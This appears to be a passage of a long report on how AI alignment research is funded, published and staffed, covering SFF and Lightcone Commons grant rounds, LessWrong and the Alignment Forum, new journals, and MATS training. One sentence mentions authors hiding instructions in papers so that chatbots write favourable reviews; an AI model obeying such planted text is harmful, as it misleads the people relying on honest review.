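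SFF's speculation grantors work in a similar way, but their choices also affect who gets into the main round. A speculation grant guarantees an applicant full consideration by the evaluators. According to SFF's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. In practice, most applicants therefore have to persuade a speculation grantor first, although an evaluator can admit a proposal without a grant if she evaluates it herself.

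SFF also has an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without taking applications. The committee can approach researchers who are too busy to write a proposal or who don't know that SFF exists, but it does little for outsiders who have no contacts among its members.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) main round in 2026 was by far its largest. It had a main track with six evaluators and two smaller tracks, on preserving freedom and on fairness in the age of AI, with three each (Shapira, 2026, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*). Applications closed on 22 April, and SFF expected to announce its recommendations in September.

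The published list contains 115 grants, worth $63.13 million in total. Tallinn contributed to all of them, and Dustin Moskovitz to 70. The median grant was $329,000. Eighteen grants of more than $1 million account for half of the money, and the 22 below $100,000 for about 1%.

The two donors' shares differ greatly from project to project:

| Recipient | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong | $671,000 | $3,011,000 |
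| Oath Technologies | $2,732,000 | $243,000 |
| METR | $2,201,000 | 0 |
| Dovetail | $19,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Formal verification research led by James Payor | $9,000 | $198,000 |

About $9 million of Tallinn's share probably consists of matching pledges, including $493,000 of his money for Lightcone and $1.4 million for METR. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* defines such pledges as promises to match outside donations up to a set amount. Recipients that fail to raise the outside money would get less than the amounts in the table.

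Not all of this money is for alignment, or even for AI. The round also supported longevity research, the Institute for Family Studies, and advocacy for self-governing jurisdictions. SFF allows its evaluators to recommend projects outside its donors' stated priorities.

SFF had estimated $14 million to $28 million for the round. In eight of the eleven rounds it announced from 2019 to 2024, the total exceeded the top of the estimate, sometimes only slightly, and it never fell below the bottom. SFF may estimate cautiously, but donors also see the evaluators' recommendations before they set their budgets, and may give more as a result. Applicants can't easily plan for this, because the money available may double after they submit their own budgets.

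The number of applications was a bigger problem than the money. Mowshowitz and his colleagues had to evaluate more than 200 proposals that had already passed the first filter. He says he often spent well over the expected 30 hours, sometimes several times as long, and still felt he had far too little time. The rules required evaluators to look at every application more than once, often in short sessions that he found unproductive. He writes that nobody could keep so many proposals in mind and that "the process was clearly breaking down".

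An evaluator who spends 30 hours on 200 proposals has nine minutes for each, including meetings and notes. For the twelve planned evaluators, the recommended time comes to 360 hours, or one hour for every $175,000 that SFF recommended. Those who worked longer will have had more time for each proposal, but SFF can't be sure that evaluators will volunteer extra hours. Better software, including AI tools, helped during the round, and Mowshowitz thought it could help much more. Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of the company that supports SFF's rounds, has since set out improvements to its tools and procedures.

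A recommendation can also change after it is announced. SFF withdrew its recommendation for a grant to John Wentworth, who works on the theory of alignment, and its published list doesn't include him. The total on SFF's website, $63.64 million, is about $510,000 more than the sum of the listed grants, possibly because it dates from before the withdrawal.

### Lightcone Commons

In the example above, other people gave $30,000 to X, which allowed the evaluator to move $30,000 to Y. A donor who cares most about Y therefore has a reason to wait until somebody else has funded X. If everyone waits, X may get nothing. The Lightcone Commons website contrasts this with ordinary investment, where people want to invest first because early money buys a larger share of the company.

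Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to make the S-process available to more donors. Its chief executive describes the rules in Habryka (2026), *Lightcone Commons*. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order she would fund them, with an amount at each step. Donors can rank projects themselves, or rank evaluators and let them choose. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to each donor's total giving in the round.

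Suppose one donor is giving away $10 million and would fund a project up to $150,000, while another is giving away $5 million and would fund the same project up to $100,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first donor pays about $66,700 and the second about $33,300. Only the first donor wants to fund the remaining $50,000, so it pays all of that, for a total of about $116,700.

Under this rule, donors gain nothing by going last, but they can still gain by hiding their interest in a project. If the second donor leaves the project out of his ranking, the first pays the full $150,000 and the second saves $33,300 for something else. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system, but thinks it will be obvious when they do. That may be true of eight donors who know one another, but the claim will be harder to defend if hundreds of new donors join.

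On top of each grant, donors pay 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators who directed the money, though large donors pay less. On the $150,000 grant, the standard fees would be $4,500 and $3,000. If donors spent $20 million through the seven evaluators Habryka had confirmed for the first round, all at the full rate, those evaluators would share $400,000, or about $57,000 each. That could be good pay, since Habryka expects a new evaluator to spend at least 60 to 80 hours on the first round.

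The fee gives evaluators a reason to do careful work that donors will trust. But it rewards them for how much money they attract, whether or not the projects turn out well. An evaluator earns the same $20,000 for directing $1 million to two large organisations as for directing it to twenty small projects, although the small projects require much more reading.

Participants can criticise a proposed grant, but no donor or evaluator can veto another's. Habryka wants people with strongly opposed views to share the costs of the projects they agree on, and a veto would let each side block the other. The drawback, as in the earlier calculation, is that the more people can act alone, the more likely one of them is to fund something harmful. Lightcone's own charity may refuse to process a grant, but the donor can then usually pay the recipient directly.

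Lightcone also dropped several of SFF's requirements. Evaluators can ignore proposals outside their expertise, and applicants don't need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms. Matching pledges get no special treatment. One commenter who had received such a pledge from SFF welcomed this, saying that much of the money recipients "raise" to meet a pledge would have arrived anyway. He thought it would be especially odd for a Coefficient grant to trigger matching money from Moskovitz, since both come from the same fortune.

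For urgent projects, donors can appoint direct grantors, who work much like speculation grantors. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round goes back into her budget. If the evaluators reject the project, her budget stays $10,000 smaller unless the donor decides to refill it.

Another commenter objected that applicants could wait two to five months for a decision. Habryka replied that only the first round closed applications early, and that he expected later waits to average about two months. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, and for most successful applicants to get some money from a direct grantor within two weeks. Even a two-month wait would be less than half of SFF's in 2026.

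The tentative donors to the first round included familiar funders. Moskovitz offered about $5 million, and Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. Two existing grantmaking funds offered about $2 million each, and two anonymous donors promised at least $5 million between them. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the round's grants and published a report on them. It had also begun hosting a call for projects that improve how people reason and form beliefs. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, the research organisation Ought sponsors the call, and applicants to the call also enter the standard round.

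### Small grants and the people left waiting

Small, rapid grants are meant for people like a researcher who needs $20,000 for six months of living costs and would gain little from a process designed for million-dollar organisations. A fund manager reads a short proposal, perhaps talks to a reference, and accepts that some grants will achieve nothing. The losses are small, and a successful project gives larger funders work to evaluate.

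The method depends heavily on a few people handling applications and emails promptly. The Long-Term Future Fund, now called the Transformative AI Fund, had trouble with this in 2023. In the discussion of its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one applicant said they had waited about four months without a decision and had received no reply to two emails. The fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails. Such a delay is harder for someone deciding whether to renew a lease or take another job than for a university employee.

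When grantmakers are scarce, small grants are the first to lose out, because they don't take proportionally less work to check. If a basic investigation takes ten hours, a grantmaker with 1,000 hours a year can investigate 100 applications. If she funds them all at $50,000 each, she distributes $5 million, compared with $500 million at $5 million each. A foundation under pressure to spend quickly will prefer the larger grants, even if some of the small projects would achieve more per dollar.

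Applicants in some countries face additional obstacles. Habryka warned in the announcement that sending grants to India or Russia was close to impossible. An Indian researcher replied that the law on foreign donations might not apply to payment for research services, and Habryka agreed to look into it. In November, Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* still included the original warning.

### Are grantmakers the main limit?

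Habryka argues that philanthropists struggle to give their money away well partly because most foundations can't attract excellent evaluators. A stronger claim is that a shortage of grantmakers, rather than of money or good projects, is now the main limit on the whole field. If that's right, a new donor should hire grantmakers before making large grants.

The evaluators' own accounts show a shortage of evaluators. Mowshowitz was short of time at SFF, and then agreed to evaluate for Lightcone too. Soares evaluated for SFF in 2025 and is on Lightcone's list for 2026. New platforms add little capacity if they compete for the same people, though Lightcone may use their time better by letting them skip proposals they know nothing about.

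Donors also have limited time. Habryka suggests that a donor who already trusts an evaluator can finish in two or three hours, while one who doesn't should set aside about ten hours to choose one. Funding projects directly takes closer to 50 hours. A busy AI company employee with $1 million to give will probably defer to someone, and a few well-known evaluators could attract most of the money from such donors.

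Yet money was also short in the same rounds. Mowshowitz said he would gladly have seen his choices receive "vastly more money" than the 2026 round would have available. He wrote before SFF announced its unexpectedly large total, so Moskovitz's contribution may have met part of that need. In 2025, too, the evaluators found more worth funding than Tallinn wanted to fund. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) listed additional recommendations for other donors. In both years, at least in the evaluators' opinion, a donor could have done good without hiring any new grantmakers.

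Acceptance rates can mislead about how selective a funder is, because they may leave out applicants rejected at an earlier stage. The service grantmaking.ai, which collects applications for funders, funded 33 of 581, or 5.7%. The UK's Alignment Project funded about 7.5%. SFF made 115 grants from the more than 200 applications that passed its speculation grantors, a rate above 50% if the total was close to 200. But the speculation grantors did much of the rejecting, and that rate leaves out the applications they turned down.

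A low acceptance rate could mean that there was too little money, that hurried grantmakers missed good proposals, or that most proposals were weak. It also overstates how many projects fail to find support, because people apply to several funders. Lightcone imported live applications from grantmaking.ai, so a project that got no funding there could still win a grant a few months later. A funder could learn more by taking a random sample of its rejected applications and paying experienced evaluators to spend a full day on each. If the evaluators would have funded many of these applications with the same budget, the field is losing good research because it has too few grantmakers. If they agree with nearly all the rejections, more grantmakers wouldn't help much.

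Coefficient's recent growth suggests that funding can grow despite a shortage of grantmakers. Part of that growth comes from very large grants such as the one to Resolution, and a single investigation for a grant that size can direct more money than SFF's entire 2026 round. The shortage therefore probably limits the variety of projects more than total spending. A well-known organisation can absorb a large grant after one investigation, while a new researcher with a modest request still needs a grantmaker who has time to read it.

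## Where is alignment research published and judged?

Alignment researchers publish on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the smaller AI Alignment Forum. They also publish on arXiv (a free server for papers that may not have passed formal review), at machine-learning conferences and on their employers' websites. Colleagues and grantmakers often read a piece of work, and form an opinion of its author, months before any formal review. Much of the early discussion happens on the two forums, which are both run by Lightcone Infrastructure, a charity in Berkeley.

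| Channel | Who may post | Who checks the work | Time to appear | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LessWrong | Anyone, after moderators approve a first post | Moderators, then readers | Minutes for established users | Lightcone's donors |
| AI Alignment Forum | Members; others can submit | Members and moderators | Immediate for members, up to three days for others | Lightcone's donors |
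| arXiv | Registered authors; newcomers may need an endorsement | Moderators, who check that a paper is suitable but don't check that it is right | Usually days | Member institutions, foundations and other donors |
| Conferences and workshops | Anyone | Volunteer reviewers, often less strict at workshops | About three months at the fastest conferences | Attendance fees and sponsors |
| Company research pages | Staff | Colleagues, and sometimes legal and communications staff | When the company approves | The company |
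| Social media | Anyone | Readers | Immediate | Mostly advertisers and subscribers |
| Private documents and chat groups | Invited people | The same people | Immediate | Mostly the participants' employers |

A single project can pass through most of these. Its authors might share a draft with friends, put the paper on arXiv, summarise it on a forum and on social media, and present it at a conference months later. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR AI, told Transformer that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. Private comments can be the most candid, but outsiders can't find out which objections the authors heard or how they answered them.

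### Votes, members and moderators

On LessWrong, readers' votes help decide which posts other people see. An author's points add up to a score called karma, and users with more karma have stronger votes. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from someone with 1,000 karma. Users can also cast a strong vote, which is worth 1 point from a new user, 6 at 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000, according to a site guide by jimrandomh and other contributors. Strong votes from two users with 25,000 karma can therefore cancel out votes from twenty new users.

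This makes it hard for a crowd of new accounts to push up a bad post. But a professor who joins to correct an error in her specialty also starts with a one-point vote, while a long-standing user may have earned a ten-point vote by writing about other subjects.

The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is more selective. Its *Welcome & FAQ!*, last revised in 2021, puts membership at 50 to 100 people. Members can post without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify, and people are likely to be invited only after several members are excited about their work. If membership is still near 100, at most one in six of the roughly 600 technical staff in McAleese's count could post directly.

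Everyone else can submit a post and get a decision within three days. Rejections include at least a sentence of explanation. The post appears on LessWrong while the author waits. The two sites share accounts and a database, and everything on the Alignment Forum is automatically copied to LessWrong. The Alignment Forum has a separate karma score, so votes on unrelated LessWrong posts don't raise an author's standing there. A board that includes representatives of major alignment organisations oversees important decisions.

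Some users have found it hard to understand how to become a member. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, one answer was to write good comments on LessWrong, attend the right event, or be "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* argued that the process probably missed people who deserved to join. Someone who had helped set up the forum replied that nearly all the researchers the founders consulted had refused to take part in an open forum because they expected poor discussion. The forum openly accepts excluding some good work to keep those researchers as readers.

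The AI Alignment Forum has had less attention than LessWrong in recent years. In November 2026 its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* still recommended the same four introductions as in 2021. Commenters had pointed out long before that the list contained nothing on interpretability, one of the most popular subjects in the field. A staff member agreed but hadn't got around to changing it.

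### Text written by AI

The moderators have had to review many submissions written by chatbots. Lightcone says new content more than tripled in 2025 and much of it broke the site's rules on AI text. Its staff rebuilt their moderation tools, which cut the time they spent on each submission by about 40%.

In early 2026 LessWrong tightened its rules on AI-written text. Text that a language model wrote or substantially revised must go in a block labelled with the model's name, even if a person edited it afterwards. Authors may still use AI for light edits, for code, and for finding facts and arguments that they then put in their own words. Detection software scores each post and automatically rejects those above a threshold. Established users had largely escaped such checks before.

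A LessWrong post is supposed to work as testimony from its author. If an author writes that a result surprised her, readers should be able to ask why and get an answer from someone who was actually surprised. A chatbot can insert a claim that the author never believed and doesn't notice when editing. This matters more for a judgement about which research direction looks promising than for a proof, which readers can check line by line whoever wrote it.

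Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, objected. He often dictates a draft, has a model rewrite it as prose in his style, and then edits the result. He feared that he would have to label several of his widely read posts as AI output, and that readers would take the label as a sign of low quality. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and that lightly edited dictation didn't need a label. They added that even users with high karma often misjudge how much an AI has changed their meaning. Their answer was reasonable, but an author who read only the written policy could easily have reached Nanda's conclusion.

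The EA Forum is a similar site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money. It had asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some overstated it and others understated it. Since July 2026 it has been trying out labels that software adds automatically (EA Forum, 2026).

### Who pays for the forums

Lightcone Infrastructure pays for both forums mainly with donations. In its December 2025 appeal, it said it had used about $3.1 million of donors' money that year. It spent $1.7 million of that on LessWrong and related projects. Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley, cost $3.6 million and earned $3.2 million, so donors covered $400,000. Donors also covered $1 million in interest on Lighthaven's mortgage, a payment Lightcone had deferred from 2024.

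Lightcone Infrastructure needed about $2 million for 2026 and hoped to raise $3 million. Its chief executive, Oliver Habryka, expected to shut it down if he couldn't secure at least $1.4 million. By June, its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page showed donations of $1,457,155, about $57,000 above that minimum, though the page may not count gifts made by other routes. SFF had also promised to add 12.5% to donations, which would be about $182,000 on the total shown.

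Lightcone's financial position then became much stronger when SFF's 2026 round recommended $3.68 million for it, most of it from Moskovitz. Even without the part that depends on matching donations, this would cover more than a year and a half of spending at the 2026 budget.

The money from Moskovitz reverses an earlier withdrawal. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* recorded $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work outside LessWrong and new projects. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, later stopped all giving in this area. In its December appeal, Lightcone complained that Coefficient, as Open Philanthropy is now called, appeared to have "some kind of blacklist" against it. But Eli Rose, the Coefficient grantmaker who had evaluated Lightcone, thought both forums had been strongly positive for AI safety. He said Good Ventures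 had left before his team decided whether to continue the funding.

Advertising couldn't replace these donors. Lightcone estimates that 20 million page views a year, at about $2 per thousand, would bring in $40,000, while LessWrong costs more than $1 million. Mikhail Samin, who advised people not to donate, argued that running the site costs much less than Lightcone spends. Rose expected extra money to have quickly diminishing returns because users write most of the content.

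Keeping the existing posts online would probably be cheap. Moderation is more expensive, because somebody has to sort through thousands of submissions to find the occasional good newcomer. If Lightcone closed, another organisation could copy the archive within days, but hiring moderators whom researchers trusted would take longer.

### How much appears where

Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI Alignment Research*, made an early attempt to map the whole literature. They collected forum posts, arXiv papers and other texts, used a language model to convert each one into a list of numbers reflecting its subject, and grouped texts with similar numbers into subfields. They found that the field was growing quickly and that its subfields differed in how their researchers communicated. A classifier trained on the collection could also find relevant papers that the team had missed.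 The study predates ChatGPT, so it describes a much smaller field than today's.

Later counts have mostly covered one channel at a time, so forums and conferences can be compared only roughly. The Alignment Forum published about 2,000 posts in its first three years, or nearly 700 a year. In 2020, in the middle of that period, the major conferences counted in *Whose Safety?* accepted only 34 safety papers. In 2025 they accepted almost 40 times as many. A forum post can be a few paragraphs long, so posts and papers aren't directly comparable. Even so, the forums hosted most public alignment discussion in 2020, and someone who reads only them now would miss a great deal.

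LessWrong's site-wide totals are a poor measure of alignment research. The site published 748 posts in November 2025, and 212 of them came from participants in Inkhaven, a residency at Lighthaven where bloggers had to publish something every day. The Inkhaven posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for the rest, but many of them had nothing to do with AI.

It is also unclear how many new researchers publish in academic venues. A reader of Transformer's article on the field's insularity claimed, without giving a source, that most participants in the MATS training programme publish at a main conference and that the others do work academics find uninteresting. MATS could settle the question by listing its alumni's papers and where they appeared.

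### What forums do well and badly

Forums attract researchers mainly because publishing there is fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. If a flaw in a safety test affects a model that a company will release next month, a conference paper in the autumn will be too late.

Forums also suit arguments that need a long exchange. One of Lightcone's donors, who had studied philosophy at the University of North Carolina, said that academic papers on these subjects took him ten times as long to write as posts. He then waited years for publication, and more years for replies from people he didn't already know, whereas replies on LessWrong came quickly. Researchers can also post failed experiments or half-finished proofs that a conference would probably reject, and students without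 a degree or a supervisor can join the discussion.

Posting ideas in public has also made alignment research easier to learn. Lightcone estimates that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to understand the field from public material, if they could at all, and that by 2020 it took 20 to 30 hours. Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

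The quality of criticism varies much more on forums than at a good journal. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new publication, say that a few online papers attract deep scrutiny while most get no expert review. They say this is partly because universities give academics little credit for careful comments on a forum. A post may draw no objections because it is correct, or because it is so long and technical that nobody qualified has read it, and its karma score doesn't show which.

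Forum writers also tend to miss earlier work. Transformer reported that researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle language, complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. A conference reviewer from that field might spot this before publication. But conference review is far from reliable. ICML, one of the largest conferences, has condemned reviewers who let ChatGPT do their reviewing. It has also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers telling chatbots to write a favourable review.

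LessWrong's reputation also makes some academics unwilling to read it. Alongside technical work, the site hosts posts on transhumanism and what Transformer calls techno-eugenics. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, has written that some established researchers think its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", meaning they know just enough to be very confident.

### Krueger's argument with forum writers

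Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023) recounts several conversations in which he urged safety researchers outside universities and large AI companies to submit their work to machine-learning venues. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Krueger thought they were missing people with useful expertise whom they had never met, at a time when mainstream researchers were becoming interested in alignment. He concluded, half-jokingly, that funders should make their money conditional on "legible outputs".

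He also suggested, more cynically, that researchers protect themselves from competition when they don't publish formally. Anyone who wants to work on their subject has to talk to them, and better-qualified outsiders can't easily show that the researchers are wrong. He said he wasn't accusing anybody of doing this on purpose.

Several readers found this implausible. The posts are free, and one reader thought them easier to read than academic papers. Another pointed out that forum writers are more likely to have their ideas taken and get fewer citations. Formatting a paper and dealing with reviewers is also tedious, which seems enough to explain why people avoid academic publishing.

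A more serious disagreement was about who benefits from a formal paper. Suppose that turning a post into a conference paper takes 100 hours and the author expects to gain only 40 hours' worth of benefit, so she doesn't write it. If the paper would save 15 hours for each of ten researchers who would never have read the post, the total benefit is 190 hours and the paper is worth writing. One commenter made this argument in general terms, and added that reviewers would quickly demolish some of the work now on the forums because it repeats research its authors haven't heard of.

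The strongest reply came from an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience and hadn't published a peer-reviewed paper in two years of full-time work. He thought that aiming for conferences would cut some people's core research by half or more, especially if it changed which problems they chose. He also doubted that the ten extra readers exist. Some researchers had told him, when he discussed their published papers with them, that he might be the first person besides their close colleagues and the reviewers to have read the papers in detail. He believed he had reached far more neuroscientists by writing posts and contacting them directly than he would have through journals.

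His approach works for someone unusually willing to write to strangers. A newcomer without a doctorate is in a weaker position, as his critic pointed out, because a published paper may be the only evidence of ability that outsiders take seriously. Krueger's advice therefore suits early-career researchers better than people with an established readership. A funder that required conference papers from everyone would waste some of its best researchers' time.

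arXiv offers a compromise, since it makes a paper easy to cite without a full review. Some commenters said that its moderators reject forum posts. Others replied that the rejected ones had been hastily reformatted, and that properly rewritten posts had been accepted. One reader suggested employing somebody to convert the best posts into papers, because a specialist would learn the procedure once and could then do it for everyone. This seems a better use of a grant than making each researcher learn it separately.

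A commenter on Krueger's post later wrote that the community had moved significantly in Krueger's direction in the two years after it was published. The rise in conference papers is consistent with that, though many of them must come from academics who never used the forums.

### Faster review

The Alignment Journal is the most ambitious attempt to combine fast publication with expert review. It began inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Eight senior editors make its scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who worked on the off-switch game, and Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of safe agents.

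The Alignment Journal normally requires authors to put a paper on a preprint server before they submit it, so readers don't have to wait for the review. Papers under review appear on the journal's homepage, and people can volunteer to review those that interest them. The journal also plans to pay reviewers and credit them by name, which would give experts a reason to do work that brings little reward on a forum. The reviewers will write their own abstract to accompany the paper. This abstract should warn readers, for instance, if the authors haven't shared the code needed to repeat an experiment.

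The journal's editors mainly want theory. A paper's central claim must still matter if you remove any particular model, dataset or benchmark from it. The off-switch inequality would pass that test easily. A paper that reported only that a steering method reduced misaligned answers in one Llama model probably wouldn't. The editors will reject most benchmark papers without review, but they want impossibility theorems, refutations, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason. They also welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in frontier models.

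This division of labour is sensible because empirical papers already have large conferences, where few reviewers may be qualified to judge an impossibility theorem about idealised agents. But the field has so few theorists that the journal will struggle to find reviewers who aren't the author's friends or rivals. It does allow members of its advisory board to act as ombudsmen for complaints against editors.

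Familiar donors fund the journal. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is paying for its first year, SFF has given additional support, and the charity Principles of Intelligence is its fiscal sponsor. Its organizers hope it will become independent later. For now, it offers researchers a more conventional form of review, but they remain as dependent on philanthropy as before.

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research publicly but doesn't publish the research itself. In *Team Discussion* (2026), its staff asked whether to cover more technical AI safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal. Dedicated meetings are another option. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has held a conference each year since 2025, and ILIAD brings together mathematicians who work on alignment. The Alignment Journal's founders warn that workshops and symposia are expensive to attend,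 filter papers poorly and don't give researchers a formal publication that helps their careers.

Preprint servers have become stricter. SocArXiv, a social science server separate from arXiv, stopped taking most new papers about AI in November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that the pause of about three months was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy. During the pause, the server still considered some empirical studies of AI in society case by case.

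arXiv's computer science section made a narrower change in late 2025. It now accepts surveys and position papers only after they have passed peer review elsewhere. Experimental papers and proofs aren't affected, but alignment researchers also write many essays on what the field should study next. The Alignment Journal turns these down too, unless they make a strong technical or conceptual contribution, so most of them will probably continue to appear on LessWrong.

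## How do people enter the field, and what limits its growth?

Most newcomers take an introductory course, learn to run experiments on models, and then do a research project with an experienced mentor. After that they look for a job or a grant. The training programmes have far more applicants than places, and their organisers say the field lacks founders, managers and mentors more than it lacks money. Many graduates go on to work in AI safety, but there seems to be no published study of how many would have done so without the training.

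### From a first course to a job

Many people first study alignment in a student group or on a course run by BlueDot Impact. Kairos, a non-profit founded in 2024, funds and advises student organisers. It used to support 15 each semester and now supports more than 100. People who want to run experiments can then learn machine-learning engineering from the curriculum of ARENA, a training programme.

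Kairos also runs SPAR, which pairs people with mentors for part-time, remote research. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos says that many of the extra applications are weak, but that the number of strong ones has risen too. Many applicants say they became interested because of recent news, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

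MATS is full-time and pays much better. In summer 2026 it gave each fellow $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus $12,000 to spend on computing. In its 12-week winter 2027 programme, MATS will pay $19,200 and provide up to $48,000 of computing to fellows on technical projects. A technical fellow can therefore cost MATS up to $67,200 before housing, meals, travel, an office and a research manager.

Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants succeed. Others join a company or a non-profit, or look for a grant to work independently. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, so BlueDot now handles many of these grants. According to Manifund, BlueDot gives up to $200,000 to someone moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and takes 12 days on average to decide. It decides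 on grants of up to $20,000 in about five days.

### How MATS chooses fellows

MATS says that it accepts about 4% to 7% of applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's records, gives the details for summer 2026:

| Stage | Applicants remaining | Share of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
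| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Appeared on at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model scored the applicants' materials after the first screen and before the mentors' review. For experimental work, research skills counted for half of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Some mentors then set their own tests, such as Neel Nanda's, which takes about 12 hours.

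Selection still depends a great deal on luck. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a successful applicant for autumn 2026 describes being rejected by eight of the nine mentor groups they tried, and earlier by two other fellowships. MATS (2026) found that, depending on the cohort, information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows.

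Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how highly mentors later rated them. The test may still be useful, because MATS had already turned away many people with low scores, and the differences among those who remained may have been too small to affect their ratings.

### References in place of credentials

MATS says it looks for people whom traditional routes would miss, and it accepts people with no machine-learning experience. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that about a third of summer 2026 applicants gave a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. When applicants have no doctorate or papers, a mentor relies more on the opinion of somebody who has worked with them.

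MATS asks every applicant to name two referees, though it contacts them only for selected candidates. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who named someone at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the rest. The referee may have helped, but people who know such a referee have often already done research in the field. Among applicants for experimental work who reached the mentors, having such a referee predicted who would be ranked only slightly better than chance.

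An outsider can get such a reference by doing a project through SPAR. That adds months to the time it takes to enter the field, and it is easier for a student with free evenings than for a parent with a full-time job.

Kairos is testing a shared database, Talent Commons, in which training programmes can record promising participants for employers to find. Participants must consent, can see everything on their profile, and can opt out. The database should help good researchers whose mentors know few employers. It could also spread one mentor's mistaken opinion to every employer who uses it, so candidates will need a way to challenge what is on their profile.

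### Offices in Berkeley, San Francisco and London

Researchers from different organisations share offices at FAR Labs in Berkeley and LISA in London, and BlueDot is building a campus in central San Francisco for more than 200 people. In a shared office, researchers can ask colleagues who know the field whether they have seen a puzzling result before, and may hear about jobs before they are advertised.

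MATS considers daily contact with other fellows and local researchers a core part of its programme. It allows remote participation case by case, depending mainly on the mentor. Kairos, whose own staff work remotely, thinks short in-person workshops are the best way to persuade people who already know about AI safety to start working on it full-time. It expected to hold six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. These are organisers' impressions, and people who can travel to California differ in other ways from those who can't.

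Living near the offices is expensive. Kairos pays up to $145,000 for generalist jobs in most places and up to $200,000, or 38% more, for the same jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area. An independent researcher on a fixed grant has to cover that difference themselves.

Foreigners also need permission to enter the United States. MATS helps fellows get a J-1 visa, which the country issues to exchange visitors. MATS's *Winter 2026* said that fellows who had trouble getting a US visa could probably work from its London office instead. They would lose contact with the larger group of researchers in Berkeley, but would keep their mentor and still share an office with colleagues.

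Location can also affect who gets grants. The Foresight Institute, which typically gives $30,000 to $100,000 to projects that use AI for science and safety, strongly prefers applicants who will work from its San Francisco or Berlin hub. A researcher in Nairobi with an equally good proposal would have to move or accept a lower chance of funding.

### What happened to the alumni

MATS says that 75% of the fellows who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. It had 446 alumni when it advertised the summer 2026 programme, so this would be about 335 people. McAleese counted 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field in late 2025. If the two figures covered the same kinds of job, about 30% of the field would have been through MATS. They probably don't match exactly, since MATS doesn't define which jobs it includes, but even half that share would be large for one programme.

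MATS also credits its alumni and fellows with more than 215 publications, which other authors have cited over 17,000 times. These totals include work that people would have done without MATS.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 responded, probably a little over a quarter of those eligible. People with good jobs are more likely to respond, so the results overstate the programme's success. The published analysis also gives inconsistent figures for the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations. Its table shows between 83% and 100% in every cohort, while its text gives 50% to 80% or more.

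The survey offers some evidence on the claim by Transformer's reader that most MATS participants publish at a main conference. Of the 106 respondents in the breakdown by cohort, about 68 had published something since MATS, and about 35 had a paper at a leading conference. Recent fellows had had little time to publish, but even among the 43 respondents from earlier cohorts, only 20 had a leading conference paper. Respondents are also probably more successful than the average participant.

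Respondents also chose the ways MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), then a stronger CV (30). Professional connections helped 24 people, and a mentor's reference helped 21. Someone who gained only a stronger CV may have taken a job that would otherwise have gone to an equally good candidate.

In an earlier survey with about 80 respondents, MATS asked how the programme had affected their publications. A tenth said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% thought the quality was "much higher" because of the programme. Most (78%) said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but "possibly" can mean almost any degree of doubt.

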